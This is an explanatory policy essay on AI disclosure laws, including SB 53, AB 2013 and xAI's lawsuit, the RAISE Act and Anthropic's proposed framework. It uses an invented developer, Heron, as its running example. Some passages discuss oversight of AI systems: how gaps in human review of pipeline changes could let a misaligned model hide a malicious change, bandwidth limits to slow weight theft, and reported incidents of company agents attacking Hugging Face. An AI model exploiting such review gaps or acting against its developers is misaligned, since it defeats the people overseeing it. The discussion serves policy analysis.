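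Some disclosures also require expensive testing. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how their internal models score on tests of research and software engineering, but these tests take a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. To limit the burden, developers could run them after each major model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Leading developers already publish scores on such tests when they release models, so their extra cost may be small.

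The cost of disclosure could be much higher for a small company, and AB 2013 covers even developers that only fine-tune an existing system. A three-person company that adapts an open-weight model to answer dentists' questions would know which dental records it used but might know almost nothing about the original training data. According to the guide on Mondaq, it isn't clear whether developers have to verify where third-party data came from.

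An example with made-up numbers shows why legislators often exempt small companies. Suppose that writing a framework, reporting to regulators and checking everything with lawyers takes eight people at $250,000 each, or $2 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $500 million (SB 53's threshold for large developers) | 0.4% |
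| $2 billion (Heron) | 0.1% |

The expense would be minor for Heron, but it might put the smallest company out of business or deter it from training its own model.

The argument against exempting developers with low revenue is that a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its developer earns. An attacker who steals a patient's records using a start-up's model does the same harm as one who uses a large company's model. A threshold based on computing power has a different weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computation.

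Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and argue that a rule's purpose should determine which threshold it uses. Computing power is a reasonable measure for a rule about catastrophic capabilities, while the number of users would suit a rule about effects on the public. They also want governments to be able to replace a measure that stops working, not just adjust its cutoff.

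A law can set different thresholds for different duties. SB 53 already requires less of smaller frontier developers. It could make them state which dangerous-capability tests they ran, but still require long risk reports only from large developers. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal to require a full report after a major jump in capability but, after an uneventful quarter, little more than confirmation that nothing has changed. States could also agree on common forms so that Heron doesn't have to describe the same incident several times for different offices. Bommasani and colleagues consider this kind of harmonization critical to keeping the burden down.

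### When can a government make a company speak?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to silence people and companies or to make them speak. Courts use three main tests for disclosure laws, and the choice of test often decides the case.

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome.

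Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to many other rules about commercial speech. Under this test, the government needs a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary. Strict scrutiny is the hardest test to pass. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, and it usually loses if a less restrictive option would have worked.

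*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, some of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply the test because the notice wasn't about the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial subject.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer parallel to AI. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because a company that explains what it considers hate speech is giving its opinion on a political controversy, not just describing a product.

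The same court ruled more clearly on 9 November 2026 in a case about climate disclosures. California can for now require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The court applied intermediate scrutiny to this rule and accepted that the state had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data.

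But the court applied strict scrutiny to two other requirements and found both probably unconstitutional. One made companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, which the companies often could only estimate. The other made them publish reports on climate-related financial risk. The court considered these reports different from historical data because companies had to predict future laws and lawsuits and make value judgements on a politically contested subject.

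According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the panel was divided and decided only whether to block the rules while the case continues. The full court or the Supreme Court could still disagree.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law unconstitutionally compelled it to speak, took its property without compensation by exposing trade secrets, and was too vague to follow. Its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", it said in the complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes.

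In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a company needs to show that it is likely to win. Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had relied on generalizations about the industry and hadn't shown how its own datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection.

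xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the most lenient test. Bernal had applied intermediate scrutiny. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually goes to court to defend free speech, took California's side on this claim. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

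The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, and cited recent rulings on climate and drug-price disclosures, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Transformer warns that a broad First Amendment victory for xAI could endanger the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling for xAI based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to laws other than AB 2013. Even if California wins, a decision that applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test would give companies more grounds to challenge other disclosure laws.

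### Which AI disclosures are most exposed?

The climate decision isn't about AI, but its reasoning suggests a rough order.

The safest disclosure requirements cover what a company itself has done, such as how much computing power it used, which tests it ran and with what results, when an incident happened, and whether outside evaluators took part. Most of AB 2013's requirements are of this kind. The weakest may be the requirement to disclose whether datasets contain other people's intellectual property, because the answer depends on third parties and sometimes on a disputed point of law.

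Requirements to disclose forecasts and value judgements are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. A law could be challenged, for example, if it made a company publish its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, state how much risk is acceptable or define political bias.

SB 53 falls somewhere in between. When a large developer summarizes its tests, it reports facts about its own product. Its framework must also describe how it approaches possible future catastrophes, which is more like a climate-risk report. California could reply that a framework mostly describes the company's own procedures, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. This is a good argument, but no court has yet ruled on it.

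Legislators can reduce the risk by asking for results instead of opinions. A requirement to report how often the model completed a given test, and under what conditions, is easier to defend than a requirement to explain whether the model is safe. It is also more useful to readers, who can then reach their own conclusions.

### One figure from inside a company

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems on which the company builds its models, even if customers can use it too. They suggest disclosing information about these models' capabilities, how the company uses them, the safety measures around them and who governs them.

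One of the four questions they would prioritize is what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. The pipeline is the software and data that produce the next model, so a mistake or sabotage there could affect every later version.

Suppose Heron's agents make 20,000 changes to its pipeline in three months and experts review 6,000 of them, or 30%, chosen at random. If one change in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, about 14 of the 20 flawed changes will enter the pipeline without an expert looking at them.

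A regulator could use the 30% figure to compare Heron with other developers, or to ask why it had fallen from 60% a year earlier. An auditor could examine a sample of the unreviewed changes. Ordinary readers would learn less from the figure, because 30% could be adequate if the experts reviewed all of the riskiest changes, but not if they reviewed only the easy ones.

A competitor could use the figure to work out how far Heron has automated its research. A spy on the staff, or a misaligned model, would learn that most changes go unreviewed, and a breakdown by part of the pipeline would show where to hide a malicious change. Publication could also encourage bad habits. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may justify their own practices by pointing to competitors with weaker ones. If the industry average were 20%, Heron might present its 30% as a success. Heron could also raise its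 figure by counting a quick glance as a review.

Charnock and colleagues see little downside to disclosing the extent and methods of review. They suggest that a later version of the measure could include the defects reviewers found, but they think this data may belong in private summaries to regulators because it could reveal gaps in oversight.

Heron should therefore give the regulator the exact share, the review methods and the trend every quarter. The auditor should also see the records behind the figures, because otherwise Heron could claim 90% and no outsider could tell whether that was true. It would be enough to tell the public whether experts review the changes and to give a broad range for the share, such as "less than half".

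### Who should see what

The table below is a proposal based on the drawbacks of disclosure described above. No current law divides information exactly this way. The proposal assumes that vetted researchers are independent people approved by a regulator or university, and that auditors work under confidentiality rules but can publish their conclusions.

| Information | Public | Vetted researchers | Auditors | Government |
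|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and list of tests run | Everything except narrow security redactions | Same as the public | Unredacted version and internal drafts where relevant | Unredacted version |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Results and conditions, without hazardous instructions | Enough detail to repeat safe versions of the tests | Raw records, including earlier and failed tests | Full results, with early warning of serious dangers |
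| Unfixed flaws | Details after a fix, if they are then safe to publish | Details needed to study or repair the flaw | Full details | Prompt notice of serious flaws |
| Safeguards | What kinds exist and how well they performed | Permission and access to test them | Exact design and monitoring records | Assessment of their strength, with details on request |
| Training data | Main sources, in a standard form | Samples and searches, with privacy protection | Full records, examined on the developer's premises | Records on request |
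| Training methods and computing power | Approximate total computing power | Aggregated figures from several developers | Details that affect safety | Exact total, and methods where they affect safety |
| Use of models inside the company | Main uses and the broad level of human oversight | Anonymized comparisons between companies | Logs and review records | Exact figures every quarter |
| Incidents | A summary after containment, with an immediate warning to victims | Anonymized reports, including near misses | Full investigation records | Prompt reports, followed by the cause |
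| Users' conversations | Statistics only | Anonymized samples | Samples needed to check a specific claim | Individual conversations only through legal process |

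## Is transparency enough without binding safety rules?

Suppose every group gets the information in that table. Heron, the invented developer, reports that its new model gives useful help with a biological weapon and that its safeguards failed in 12 of 40 tests. Auditors confirm the figures and journalists write about them. Heron releases the model anyway. If its own framework doesn't forbid the release, Heron hasn't broken SB 53. The European Commission could order Heron to restrict or withdraw the model, but the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois give no official a similar power.

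OpenAI publicly rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks and released it. The decision may have been reasonable, but no American law required anyone outside the company to agree with it.

### Disclosure first

The first campaigners for transparency laws mostly accepted this limit deliberately. Ball and Kokotajlo wrote their proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation in October 2024, weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. Both were deeply uncertain about how far AI would advance, and they feared that a misinformed public could pass "clueless laws" or do nothing when a response was needed.

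Besides early announcements of major new capabilities, they wanted companies to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and to protect whistleblowers. Companies would also publish safety cases, arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Scientists and the public would look for mistakes in the safety cases, but regulators wouldn't have to approve them.

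Anthropic argued similarly in July 2025 that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would do more harm than good. Disclosure, it said, would meanwhile give policymakers evidence about whether they needed further rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might eventually help make biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then, he argues, might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

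The California report on frontier AI proposed a version of this called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who developed the idea further in November 2026, write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Anthropic took a similar view when it endorsed the bill in 2025, calling it a strong foundation and asking for more detail about developers' tests.

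So these supporters saw disclosure as a first stage. The weak point is that neither Anthropic's 2025 proposal nor Ball and Kokotajlo's specifies what evidence would justify moving to stronger rules, so a legislator who opposes such rules can always ask for more evidence.

### A power to stop a release

Others thought from the start that disclosure was too little. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections, verification and safety committees, and concludes that SB 53 isn't enough. ARI quotes Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

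The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute made a broader criticism in a 2021 article on "transparency-washing". She examined transparency initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook and argued that they divert attention from the companies' power and from what the law should require of them. On this view, even honest and detailed disclosure can be a distraction, because legislators spend their time on reporting procedures instead of regulating the companies' conduct.

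If she is right, companies should support disclosure and resist binding rules. Anthropic no longer fits this description. Amodei now says it is "time to go beyond transparency" and wants a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay offers this as one way to do it:

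1. A developer tests its models for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. It publishes a summary of the results.
2. An independent evaluator, with access to the models and the unredacted reports, publishes its own view of the developer's conclusions.
3. A government agency checks whether the developer published what it had to, and whether the evaluator was qualified, independent and had enough time and access. It also checks whether the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.
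4. If something is wrong, the agency can seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases it can restrict a model that is already in use.

One suggested protection against abuse would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. In Heron's case, the agency could then act on the danger itself only if Heron or its evaluator had called the remaining risk significant. Heron would have a strong reason to avoid calling the risk significant and to look for a lenient evaluator. To address the second problem, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

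The draft bill that Anthropic later gave to members of Congress is narrower, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, so an ordinary hospital break-in wouldn't count.

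On 30 November Amodei went further, proposing risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before it uses a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor. He still opposes a general pause. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider this inadequate and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

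The strongest reason for caution about giving an agency the power to block AI models is that it might use that power badly. Amodei himself wants protection against political favouritism. An agency that can't reliably judge a model may also block a safe one, or approve a dangerous one and give its developer an official endorsement.

### Have the early supporters moved?

Most AI developers have changed their position on regulation, but in different directions. OpenAI had argued against separate state rules and for a single national framework. On 9 September 2026, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI also backed four California bills. According to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*,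 it hadn't endorsed some of them before and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed in June about what should happen when a model does poorly in an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release.

Ball's and Kokotajlo's views have diverged. In a June interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), Ball, now at OpenAI, argued against leaving decisions about frontier AI to a small group of government officials. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which now wants the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together.

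| | Position in 2024 or 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Require disclosure and keep standards flexible | Require outside evaluation and let the government block dangerous models |
| OpenAI | Avoid separate state rules | Require national testing, assessment and incident reporting |
| Dean Ball | Publish safety cases without government approval | Avoid concentrating decisions among a few officials |
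| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same as Ball | Open almost all research under a US–China agreement |

The companies' new positions are still only proposals. Both companies can ask for strong laws knowing that Congress may not pass them. A better test will be whether they keep supporting a specific bill once it has a chance of passing.

### Opening the research itself

The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, which a METR staff member discusses on the blog Planned Obsolescence, relies on what it calls total research transparency. Under the plan, anyone could see nearly everything a company's researchers can see, including training code, model designs and results, and could run the same experiments. The model's weights would remain secret, even from the company's own researchers, as would customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

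Plan A would put this research in monitored data centres. Outsiders could buy computing time there or ask an AI to search the records for them. To make it hard to smuggle out the weights, the data centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and copy it to a public database. If the weights took up two terabytes, a thief who somehow had the entire connection would need:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

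This would give the monitors some time to notice, though a slow leak might look like ordinary traffic.

The METR writer bases the case for such openness on working on the Frontier Risk Report. METR had to justify in advance how each fact it wanted to publish related to the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. For months, only a few METR employees could discuss the companies' answers, and new considerations came up as soon as more people could see the answers.

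Total transparency would also make rules easier to enforce. If developers agreed not to use a dangerous training method, outsiders could check the training runs to see whether anyone had used it. They could also check whether a company had trained a model to be secretly loyal to the company.

The security objection to transparency is that methods are much harder to contain than weights, because people can remember ideas. Plan A's supporters guess, very roughly, that about 67% of advances in algorithms would leak under total transparency, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities, and secret projects could use the leaked advances. They accept this risk because they consider bad regulation a bigger danger than secret projects, but a reader who fears a covert weapons programme could reasonably disagree.

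The other problem is that companies would lose the value of their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The METR writer concedes both points and expects a more limited system based on outside audits. Supporters reply that a company has less reason to rush into a risky new technique if its rivals can copy it immediately.

This reply depends on the rest of the agreement. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities can take more risks when the race is close. Plan A would also limit how fast companies could advance. A country that adopted the openness without the limits might help the least careful developer catch up. Researchers might also avoid tests that could produce embarrassing results, as they might under any duty to publish.

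### Objections to disclosure laws

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of binding rules. He has encouraged "self-policing" and objects to anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In the same article, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, replies that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that the reasons for their behavior are becoming harder to understand.

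Some critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked in July whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. That argument was about Chinese AI models, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). But after OpenAI's announcement in September, critics close to the White House made a similar charge about safety rules, saying they would protect dominant companies and raise costs for smaller ones. OpenAI responded that the rules should apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models and shouldn't restrict open models, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

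The charge that regulation favors established companies is weak against SB 53, because most of the law's duties apply only to large developers. It is stronger against a system that tests models and can block their release. Anthropic's framework would cover a well-funded challenger with almost no sales if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A delayed release could hurt such a company more than an established one.

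Improve the News' *California Senate Passes AI Safety Bill* summarizes two other complaints about SB 53, that it regulates developers based on their size instead of their models' risk and that its costs fall hardest on small developers. It is difficult to address both, because if California ignored size, it would have to cover more small companies.

Critics also call regulation premature, arguing that the evidence of danger is too limited to justify it, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded in 2025. This objection is stronger against a licensing system than against a disclosure law, which would help supply the missing evidence. Some opponents of heavy regulation accept this. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 because SB 53 leaves room for experimentation while giving the state useful information.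 It also says the law's value will depend on how California carries it out.

The complaint about duplicate state laws is partly right, since deadlines and registration rules differ. But most of the requirements are the same. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described the three states as moving towards a common baseline.

### Will the evidence arrive in time, and will anyone act on it?

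Many people in this debate agree that AI could be dangerous. They disagree more about whether governments will respond to evidence and how long governments have to act.

New information changed some minds in 2026. Amodei says he was persuaded that the risks had become definite by the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find security flaws. OpenAI changed its position after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But little of this information came from mandated disclosure. Anthropic chose to announce what Mythos Preview could do, and Hugging Face detected the attack itself. California's first summary of incident reports still hasn't appeared. So there is some evidence that information leads to action, but not yet that disclosure laws supply the kind of information that does.

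The timing problem is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a good safety rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year. A rule written today has a 40% chance of being good, and one written after two years of disclosure has an 80% chance. Over T years, the expected benefits in billions of dollars are:

Act now: 0.4 × 10 × T = 4T

Wait two years: 0.8 × 10 × (T − 2) = 8T − 16

Waiting and acting now prevent the same amount of harm if the danger lasts four years. If it lasts six years, waiting prevents $32 billion of harm, compared with $24 billion for acting now. If it lasts three years, waiting prevents $8 billion, compared with $12 billion for acting now.

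Legislators could also act now and rewrite the rule after two years, which would prevent $40 billion of harm over six years. Waiting is better only if the early rule itself does damage or, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues fear, proves hard to change. Including irreversible disasters, which the calculation leaves out, would strengthen the case for acting early.

Amodei thinks AI could reach the level of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if current trends continue for another year or two. Someone who believes this can't wait long for better evidence, unlike someone who expects slower progress.

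Legislators could reduce the disagreement by specifying in advance what evidence would trigger binding rules. For example, a law could require all large developers to pass an outside test before their next release if an independent evaluator finds that any released model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. People who doubt the danger exists could support this, since they would expect the requirement never to take effect.

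### Do disclosure laws lead to stronger ones?

State legislation since 2024 gives some support to the idea of disclosure as a first step. Technology companies strongly opposed SB 1047, which would have made them liable if their models caused serious harm. Newsom vetoed it but commissioned an expert report. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* credits that report's recommendations with shaping SB 53. New York and Illinois then built on SB 53.

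| Bill | What it added or would have added | Power to stop a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Liability, safety protocols and annual outside audits from 2026 | Yes, through the courts |
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act, final version signed March 2026 | Faster incident reports and registration | No |
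| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Annual outside audits from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | State recognition and registration of auditors | No |

Illinois's audit duty is the best evidence that a disclosure law can lead to a stricter one, but the disclosures probably weren't the reason. Amodei's essay, from the month before the attack on Hugging Face, lists SB 315 among the bills Anthropic had helped to pass, and SB 53 had then been in force for only about five months. It seems more likely that SB 53 gave legislators a text that the companies had accepted, which Illinois could add to without repeating the whole debate. Illinois's audits will still start two years later than SB 1047's would have.

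New York is evidence for the opposite view. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After California passed SB 53, a weaker law, New York replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's. It removed the ban and lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation to California's level.

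Congress could repeat either pattern. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, September 2026) describes a Senate bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) describes bipartisan proposals that go much further, with audits, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

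A federal disclosure law could give legislators in every state a base to build on, or let Congress claim to have dealt with the problem. Which it does depends largely on how it affects state law. In June Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as its own framework. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If negotiations in Congress kept that clause but removed the power to block dangerous models, Illinois could lose its audits and get very little in return.
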